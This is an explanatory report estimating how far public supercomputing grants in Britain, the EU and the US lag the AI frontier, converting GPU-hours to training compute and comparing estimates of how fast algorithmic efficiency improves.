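# How far behind the AI frontier a public computing allocation can reach, and when that becomes hazardous

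## What does it mean for a public allocation to be years behind the frontier?

National supercomputing programmes grant researchers and firms time on publicly funded machines. The chip time granted to one project is called an allocation, and even a generous one is far smaller than the computing a leading AI company uses to train its largest model. A project therefore cannot use its allocation to train a model that matches the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models that companies have released at a given date. (Companies also hold stronger models that they have not released.) But the computing needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so an allocation too small to train today's leading model may be enough to train an equally capable one a few years later.

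GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a small, well-documented example. OpenAI trained it on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours, at a cost of about $43,000, according to figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. By March 2026, contributors to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a compact open-source program for training language models, could beat GPT-2's score on a bundle of 22 tests using eight Nvidia H100 chips for about two hours, or 16 chip-hours, at a cost of $48. A public grant of 1,000 chip-hours in 2019 would have covered less than a fifth of OpenAI's run. The same number of hours on H100s in 2026 would be enough to train a model of that quality about 60 times.

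GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and Karpathy says talking to its modern equivalent is like talking to a kindergartener. The example also combines two causes, because the H100 is a much faster chip than the TPU v3 and training methods have improved. Separating them requires a few units of measurement.

### Counting the computing

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, describes two main ways to estimate the total when a developer does not publish it.

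One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. For a transformer, the standard design for language models, the count is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

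The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%.

Public programmes grant time in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. To compare a grant with a frontier training run, GPU-hours have to be converted to FLOP. In another of the Commission's examples, a run of 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, roughly half of the chip's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The rate depends heavily on the chip. The V100, which OpenAI used for an image model in 2020, has about an eighth of the H100's peak speed. A programme that replaces its machines can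 therefore give each project several times more training compute for the same number of GPU-hours.

Large AI data centres contain a mixture of chips, so analysts describe their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their combined speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database adds up the peak speeds of all the chips in 8-bit arithmetic and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the speed of one H100. GPU-hours measure work done rather than capacity. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The Commission's run of 370,000 GPU-hours would occupy it for about 15 minutes if the run could be spread over every chip.

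### Stages of training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives feedback on the results. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from making pre-training a million times larger, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Since then, developers have shifted their emphasis to reinforcement learning on top of a pre-trained model, which has produced large improvements in mathematics and software work.

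This shift makes training compute a looser guide to capability. Until about September 2024, most language models had used a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement learning methods then allowed developers to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million and $2 million. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on many tasks, so the most capable model may not be the one trained with the most compute.

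The training stage also affects how much computation a grant holder gets from a GPU-hour. When Epoch AI converts training compute into dollars, it assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning yields about half as many operations as an hour of pre-training on the same chip.

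There is also some doubt about which compute to count. Published figures for training compute usually cover only the final run. They leave out experiments and the compute behind any larger model that generated training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A public project needs compute for the same purposes, and its failed runs and trial experiments normally come out of the allocation. Dividing the whole grant by the amount needed for one successful run, as the GPT-2 example did, therefore overstates what the grant can train.

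### The efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year, through better algorithms, data and training methods. If the gain were 3, a capability that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years ago would take 10²⁴ today. According to a post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 (2020) on a broad test of academic knowledge, with about the same training compute. The post also describes the gain as an increase in "effective compute", because better methods act as if they multiplied the compute that a developer already has.

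Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this into a simple model. The performance *p* of an AI system depends on the compute budget *b* through a function for algorithmic efficiency, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). The budget depends on the money invested, *i*, through the price performance of hardware, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Combining the two gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve with time, so the same money buys more performance each year. The same model applies to a public allocation, with GPU-hours in place of money and the speed of the programme's chips in place of price performance.

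Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of increased compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that everyone's existing budget, including those of the largest companies, now reaches a higher level. By the time an academic group can train last year's leading model, the frontier has therefore moved. The simplest version of their model assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods, an assumption they later relax. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so a public project may get the improvements late or have to rediscover them.

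### Lag and wait

"Years behind" can mean either a lag or a wait. The lag is the age of the frontier capability that an allocation can reproduce today. The wait is the number of years until an allocation can reproduce today's frontier capability.

Two people walking along the same path show why the lag and the wait differ. They set out together at noon, one at 5 kilometres an hour and the other at 4. At two o'clock the faster walker is at kilometre 10 and the slower one at kilometre 8. The faster walker passed kilometre 8 at 1:36, so the slower walker's lag is 24 minutes. The slower walker will reach kilometre 10 at 2:30, so the wait is 30 minutes. By then the faster walker will be at kilometre 12.5, and the slower one will be further behind.

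The lag is how long ago the frontier was at the level an allocation can reach now, and the wait is how long the allocation will take to reach today's frontier. They would be equal if both sides advanced at the same speed. The frontier advances through better methods and more compute, and training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. An allocation gains from better methods too, but unless its size also grows fivefold a year, it advances more slowly and its wait is longer than its lag. Both depend on how much more compute a frontier run uses than the allocation provides, and on how fast each side improves.

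The same distinction appears in comparisons of closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the WeirdML coding benchmark, takes the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 crossed several of the same benchmark thresholds 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months could count as the gap in September 2024, looking forward from o1-preview, or as the gap in January 2025, looking back from R1. The team chose to look back because that gap is complete. Nobody knows yet when an open model will match today's best closed model. The wait for a public allocation is also a forecast, which assumes that recent trends continue, while an estimate of the lag can be tested against evidence available now.

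### Compute, capability and time

Being behind the frontier can mean a gap in compute, capability or time, and discussions often conflate the three. The compute gap is a ratio: a frontier run may use thousands of times more FLOP than a grant provides. The capability gap is a difference in what the models can do, which people usually express in points on an index. The time gap is the lag or the wait, in months or years. Working out one gap from another requires further information.

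Epoch AI's data include a model that is far more capable than its training compute alone would suggest. Epoch scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In the figures behind its comparison of open and closed models, xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, has an ECI of 147 and an estimated training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six and a half months later, in January 2026, has an ECI of 148 and an estimated training compute of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, smaller by a factor of 86. That factor is only a rough guide, because Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, which allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction.

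The same gap in capability can also correspond to different lengths of time. Epoch AI calculated that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one once the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would make the lag six months. The time a gap represents also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Eight points is seven months of progress at the faster pace and sixteen months at the slower.

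### Who wants to know

People who argue for wider access to computing want the lag to be short. Pilz and colleagues expect a wider range of uses when capabilities reach small research groups and individuals, because these have broader interests than companies do. A statement in a February 2026 press release about the International AI Safety Report called "fair access to compute and data" essential, in a passage about India and the Global South. A researcher who only wants answers from a frontier model can pay to use one through its developer's interface, and is then hardly behind at all. The lag matters to researchers who need to build a model, alter it deeply or examine how training shaped it, because developers usually let outsiders only query a closed model or, at most, partly retrain it.

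People who worry about misuse are more interested in the delay. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with designing biological weapons, will mostly appear first in the largest companies' models. Other groups then become able to train models with the same capabilities, whether or not the companies restrict access to their own. Heim and Pilz call the time in between a critical period, when governments can prepare and leading companies can use their stronger models to build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works everywhere, because in biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage even against a better model. The concern also extends well beyond holders of public grants, since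 anyone able to rent the same number of GPU-hours could train the same model.

Some hazards do not fit this picture of a frontier and its followers because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, specialised biological models can need very little compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. At the Commission's conversion rate, that is less than 60 GPU-hours, or two and a half days on a single H100.

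## How much computing does a public programme give one project?

Most public grants that a newcomer can expect to win provide 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours. A few projects a year receive a million or more, which is near the 2.788 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model it released in December 2024.

### Standard grants in Britain and the European Union

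Britain's national programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), gives researchers and smaller firms free time on public supercomputers. Its main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the government's guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A GH200 is about as fast as an H100 for training.

The easiest grant to get is the Gateway route, for people who are new to supercomputers or want to test code. UKRI, the national research funder, offers 10,000 GPU-hours through this route in its call *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The hours must be used within three months, which is enough to run four or five chips day and night. Small and medium-sized firms can apply for 20,000 GPU-hours through Rapid Access. A larger route called Innovator closed in January 2026, and in the summer the *AI open access call* took over part of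 its role, with a much higher limit of 1.4 million GPU-hours.

In the European Union, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking owns a network of supercomputers and grants time on them through centres called AI Factories. *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a set of slides from the Czech national supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, describes three access routes for industry. Their allocations are close in size to the British ones, although the largest is bigger.

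| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Playground | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | New users |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | First-time users, tests of code |
| UK Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized firms |
| EU Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | Firms with some supercomputing experience |
| UK Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Larger research projects |
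| UK AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | AI for science |
| EU Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | Firms training large models |

The upper limits are a poor guide to what most projects get. More than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI in January 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An equal split of the machine among 350 projects would give each about 15 chips, or roughly 34,000 GPU-hours over three months. The typical project probably has less, since a few large ones pull the average up.

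The open access call had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year running continuously. Five projects at the maximum allocation would use 7 million of those hours. At the minimum of 50,000 hours, the budget would cover 160 projects.

### Competition for the time

Even the small grants involve some luck. UKRI releases a limited number of Gateway hours every fortnight. A staff member briefly reviews each application and places it in one of three tiers. A partial lottery then decides among the better ones, with priority for people who have not used AIRR before. Those who miss out have to apply again. In the open access call, each applicant reviewed up to five other proposals, and those who didn't submit their reviews on time were excluded. A partial lottery followed.

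An official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics counted 414 projects from 43 universities in the programme's first phase and found that capacity had met demand. It also found early signs of strain as new routes opened, particularly the start-up route run by Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the evaluation.

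Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* advertises up to 1 million GPU-hours for each start-up. In the first three months, the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That averages about 335,000 hours per application. Isambard-AI would need about seventeen months to supply all those hours, even with no other users. The fund doubled the compute on offer in June 2026, but most of that demand is still unmet.

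Canada's 2025 competition instead handled excess demand by scaling down GPU requests, so a team could win and still receive less than it asked for (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025).

National machines also provide only part of the computing researchers use. A survey by the consultancy Technopolis, which Salmon also reports, found that they provide just under a third of British academics' computing. The survey probably reached more users of national facilities than of other machines, so the true share may be lower.

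### The exceptional awards

In 2024 a European Union contest awarded four start-ups a total of 8 million GPU-hours on two EuroHPC machines, an average of 2 million each, to use over twelve months. According to LUMI, the Finnish-hosted supercomputer that supplied part of the time, the contest drew 94 proposals, so about one in 24 succeeded.

Its successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is larger. The European Commission launched it in February 2026, asking for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and has since chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build the model and release it openly. The prize is up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for one year, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. JUPITER, the network's largest machine, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, so 2.5% of JUPITER alone is about 600 chips, or 5.3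 million GPU-hours over the year. The full prize would be bigger because the percentage applies to the whole network.

The US Department of Energy routinely makes awards of this size, though mostly for scientific simulation. Its INCITE programme allocates 60% of the computing time on the leading machines at two national laboratories. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) lists 75 projects for 2026, chosen from 143 proposals. For 2027, INCITE expects awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per machine. A node is one server, with four AMD GPUs on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge and six Intel GPUs on Aurora at Argonne. Even the smallest expected award is therefore at least 2 million GPU-hours, more than the British ceiling.

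A few INCITE projects train AI models. Venkatasubramanian Viswanathan of the University of Michigan received a million node-hours (6 million GPU-hours) on Aurora for 2026 to build foundation models (large general-purpose models) for materials science. Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals received 1.3 million node-hours (7.8 million GPU-hours) for models of molecules that act on RNA. Anyone in the world may apply to INCITE, but applicants must convince both a scientific panel and the laboratories' engineers that their team is ready to run at that scale.

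The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot, is at the other end of American provision. Slides from Texas Tech University, *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), describe two kinds of request. A start-up request needs a short project description and leads to a capped award within two weeks, while a full-scale request needs a three-page proposal. The pilot pooled donated and public machines, so its hours come in many forms. The cloud company Voltage Park gave a million H100-hours to the entire programme, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That is less than Britain's open access call can give one project. The grants website Granted AI reports in *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* that the pilot served about 900 teams. If so, an equal share of the gift would be about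 1,100 hours a team.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

An H100-class chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. Training never reaches that rate. At 35 to 40% utilisation, a chip performs between 1.26 and 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour is a reasonable round number.

A Gateway grant of 10,000 hours is then about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the open access ceiling of 1.4 million hours is about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

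The estimate can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, because its developers published its GPU-hours and the figures needed to count its operations directly. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 2.788 million GPU-hours gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, about a tenth below the round number. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

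The European Commission's worked example uses a considerably higher rate, 1.8 × 10¹⁸ per hour, because it assumes utilisation at the top of Epoch AI's range. DeepSeek's engineers were experts at using their chips efficiently, so a university team on its first large run is more likely to fall short of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ than to beat it. That rate also applies only to pre-training, and the rate would be lower for reinforcement learning.

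By this measure, the largest British grant would cover half of a DeepSeek-V3 training run, and a Gateway grant would cover less than 0.5% of one.

### A whole national machine

No standing access route gives one project an entire national supercomputer, but a government could still decide to do so. The terms of the open access call allow UKRI and the science ministry to pause other users' access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". If Britain gave one project all 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI for 90 days, it would get 5,448 × 24 × 90, or about 11.8 million GPU-hours. That would supply 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for four training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

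At least one public award is already this large. A nuclear physics project led by Gaute Hagen at Oak Ridge holds 2.4 million node-hours across three American machines for 2026, according to INCITE's award list (2026). Counting the GPUs in each node, that is about 12 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the Isambard-AI case, although on slower chips and for simulations.

Switzerland has come closest to using a national machine this way for a language model. Its public universities and national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, an open model released in 2025, on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, using up to 4,096 GH200 chips at once. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or almost 5 million GPU-hours at the rate above.

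Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, one of the largest private machines, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 275 times that of Isambard-AI. The table shows how long Colossus 2 would take to do the same work if a single job could use the whole machine.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | FLOP | Same hours on Colossus 2 | Rental value at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grant (UK Gateway) | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | 24 seconds | $30,000 |
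| Largest standard UK grant | 1.4 million | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 56 minutes | $4.2 million |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 11.8 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | just under 8 hours | $35 million |

### What the hours would cost to rent

The $3 price in the table comes from the cheap reproduction of GPT-2 in March 2026, which cost $48 for 16 H100-hours. Prices vary with contract length, provider and the quality of the network between the chips. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour when it valued its final run at $5.6 million, and at that rate every figure in the last column falls by a third.

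A small grant is worth about $30,000, roughly the price of a good laboratory instrument. Many university groups could find that much for a project they cared about, as could a small company or a determined individual, but few could find the $4.2 million that a larger grant is worth. The larger public grants therefore do more to provide computing to people who would not otherwise have it.

Britain has begun to offer credits with commercial cloud providers in place of chip time. Its *Cloud access call* of July 2026 offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each. At $3 per GPU-hour and roughly $1.30 to the pound, £400,000 buys a little over 170,000 GPU-hours, somewhat more than the old Innovator maximum. The large cloud providers often charge more than $3, so firms may get fewer hours.

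Companies that receive free computing must still fund part of the project themselves, because subsidy rules limit how much of its cost the public grant can cover. Universities are exempt. In the open access call, the limit for a small firm doing industrial research was 70%. If the government valued 1.4 million hours at $4.2 million, the firm would need a project with $6 million of eligible costs and would have to fund the other $1.8 million itself. For work closer to a product, the limit was 45%, which would raise the firm's share to more than $5 million.

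### Why a project can use less than its grant

Each project has a deadline. UKRI does not let Gateway projects postpone their start after it makes an award, and it extends them only in exceptional circumstances. A project that has used more than 90% of its hours before its deadline can ask once for another 50%, so a quick, well-prepared team can reach 15,000 hours. Slower teams may not use all of their original 10,000. For Innovator grants, UKRI treated the first month as a trial for teams with no earlier award and released the full amount only after they had shown that their plans worked.

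Training one large model also requires many chips at the same time. Spread evenly over a year, 1.4 million GPU-hours would keep only 160 chips running. A team that wanted to finish a run in a month would need over 1,900 at once, more than a third of Isambard-AI. The open access call sets usage quotas to keep access fair, which makes such a burst harder to arrange. Programmes deduct GPU-hours only while a job runs, but queueing still takes up days, so a project with a three-month limit can run out of time before it uses its allocation.

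Machines also break and stand idle. In *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, Ai2, an American non-profit that trains open models, describes its clusters by their availability (how often the hardware is healthy and ready) and occupancy (how much of the available time jobs fill). The 90-day calculation for Isambard-AI assumes 100% for both. If each were 95%, the total would fall from 11.8 million GPU-hours to 10.6 million, and the 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²⁵. When a fault stops a long run, the team has to restart from the last saved copy of the model and loses the work done since.

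Experiments usually take up a larger share of the allocation. DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours exclude its earlier research and trial runs, according to the company's report. If a project with 1.4 million GPU-hours used half of them to find settings that work, it would have 9 × 10²³ FLOP left for its final run, about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's. Many projects never attempt one big run. A team from Manchester and University College London used 50,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to build over 600 small models that forecast financial data, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. That is about 83 GPU-hours, or 10²⁰ FLOP, per model. The team wanted to learn whether specialised training beats general-purpose forecasting models, which many small runs could answer better than one large run.

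The type of chip makes the largest difference. The two machines behind the 2024 European contest use Nvidia A100s and AMD MI250Xs, whose peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic are about a third and two-fifths of an H100's. An average award of 2 million hours there was equivalent to roughly 600,000 to 800,000 H100-hours. Viswanathan's 6 million hours on Aurora convert at a higher rate, because its Intel chips have a rated peak of about four-fifths of the H100's. At the same utilisation, the award would come to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is optimistic, because most training software is written for Nvidia chips first and runs less efficiently on others.

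Some public hardware is even less common. In 2025, NAIRR's catalogue included two wafer-sized Cerebras systems in Pittsburgh, a San Diego machine built from Intel's Gaudi accelerators, and a test centre at Argonne that added three further designs. Teams have to adapt their code before they can use these machines, which sometimes takes weeks. The British programme now has a milder version of this problem. In October 2026 it replaced its Intel-based machine in Cambridge with Zenith, which it built with AMD, and Gateway teams choose between Zenith and the Nvidia chips in Bristol.

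A group of universities in northern England shares a machine called Bede, which has both GH200s and V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) encourages staff to apply because the V100s have spare capacity, while demand for the GH200s exceeds supply. A V100 runs at an eighth of an H100's speed, so 10,000 hours on V100s provide only about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

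## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 1.3× to about 60× a year, and the capability a grant can reach depends heavily on the rate. If a frontier model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train three years ago, an equally capable model would still take about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP today at 1.3× a year, more than twice the largest standard British grant. At 20× a year, it would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of a Gateway grant.

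Policy documents quote figures from different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about the evidence and partly because they measure different things under the same name.

### A halving every eight months

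Most later work starts from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They collected the release date, training compute and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted statistical models relating the three. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8× reduction per year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×.

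Developers' budgets grew as their methods improved, so a better score could come from either. Ho's team tried dozens of statistical models and got a wide range of answers. They also assumed that every company's methods were equally good on any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, later argued that this assumption could have greatly distorted the result, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho reports this criticism in a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, which recalculates the interval with newer data and gives a wider range of 1.5× to 64× a year.

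The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress. A public project would want to use the estimate to predict how well models trained on small compute budgets would perform, but Ho's team warned against this because some innovations help more at some scales than at others.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Followers and leaders can gain from better methods at different speeds. Frontier progress is the improvement leading companies get from better methods, on top of what they get from more compute. The catch-up rate is the efficiency gain for those who reproduce a capability after someone else has reached it. How far a public allocation lags the frontier depends mainly on the catch-up rate.

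Catching up is probably faster than frontier progress. Followers know that the goal is reachable, some of the leader's methods become public, and a stronger model can write training material for a weaker one. Catching up is also easier to measure, since that takes only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress directly would require knowing, for example, what 2012 methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them.

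*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained most of the performance, and its share rose from 77% for the best model early in the period to 88% for the best one late in it. Below the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. The smallest training run that a major developer used to score 15% shrank 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7× a year. With smaller developers included, it shrank about 8,000-fold.

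Only part of that gain was open to everyone. Mertens and colleagues estimated that improvements shared across the whole field cut the compute needed by 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5× a year. The rest came from particular developers and models. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, the more efficient models were 41 times as compute-efficient as the less efficient ones. A public team that performs like the small developers in this data can count on little more than the shared gain.

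### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

The simplest way to measure the catch-up rate is to pick a score, find the first model that reached it, and then find every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models, on a chart of compute against release date, gives the yearly gain.

Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability fell for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line to the compute needed to reach that score over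 time. The median fall was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57×. Taking other research into account, he settled on 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Scher checked the result against two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. On the 57× trend, a fall of that size should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits it well. But the newer model is a reasoning model and generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so the extra compute needed to run it offset some of the reduction in training compute.

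The individual lines vary much more than the median suggests. The compute needed fell 2× a year on the slowest line and 30,000× on the fastest. The fastest line, for a score of 45, starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, which is too short a time for much invention. Ho and others found an even more extreme case in GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release. If that rate held for a year, compute would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million.

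Several features of the method produce results like these. Scher had only two models for each of the three highest levels that had a line. The method always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so any underestimate is likely to end up on the line. An early version of his analysis gave about 200× a year because of a couple of faulty estimates, which he then corrected. The lines for low scores start too high because earlier, weaker models that used less compute, such as GPT-3.5, had no compute estimate. This makes GPT-4 the first model in the data above 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. The next low-compute model then appears to be a huge improvement on GPT-4, when it should have been compared with a much smaller model.

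One reader objected under the post that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the result. The reader argued that both had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and were easier to catch up with than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader withdrew the claim but noted that removing so little data had still changed the average considerably.

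The reader's other objections still held. Developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time, so later models' scores overstate their ability. Reasoning models also shift computation from training to use. The reader therefore expected real catch-up to be slower than Scher's lines, but agreed that 3× a year was too low.

### Fitting a statistical model

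The alternative is to assume a formula that connects compute, methods and capability, and to estimate its terms from many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method that now produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the amount of capability that extra compute brings, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

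The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta models, each with four models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Small changes in *k* have large effects because it is in an exponent. The original LLaMA family's *k* of 0.18 implies that the compute needed falls 5× a year, while the Llama 3.1 family's *k* of 0.12 implies 20×. The team could not explain the difference. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1× to 50×.

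Ho and colleagues also tried other approaches on the same data. When they estimated *k* from every model with a known compute figure, the gain dropped to 2.7× or 3.5× a year, depending on which models they counted as leading. An ordinary regression gave 20×, but regression struggles to separate better methods from rising budgets. They also fitted lines through the models that used the least compute for their performance, as Scher did later. The lines gave a median of about 10× a year but ranged from 2× to 400×, and the team considered them less reliable than its main estimate.

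So the choice of method alone changes the answer from about 3× to 20×. Another weakness of the formula is that it treats better methods as equally useful at every scale.

The same paper tests for benchmark tuning by comparing models' capability scores on benchmarks that leading developers report with their scores on benchmarks that developers do not report. Models did slightly better on the reported ones, by the equivalent of two or three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about models in general, but less so about Scher's lines, which pick out the models with the most surprising scores for their compute. Those models may be the most heavily tuned.

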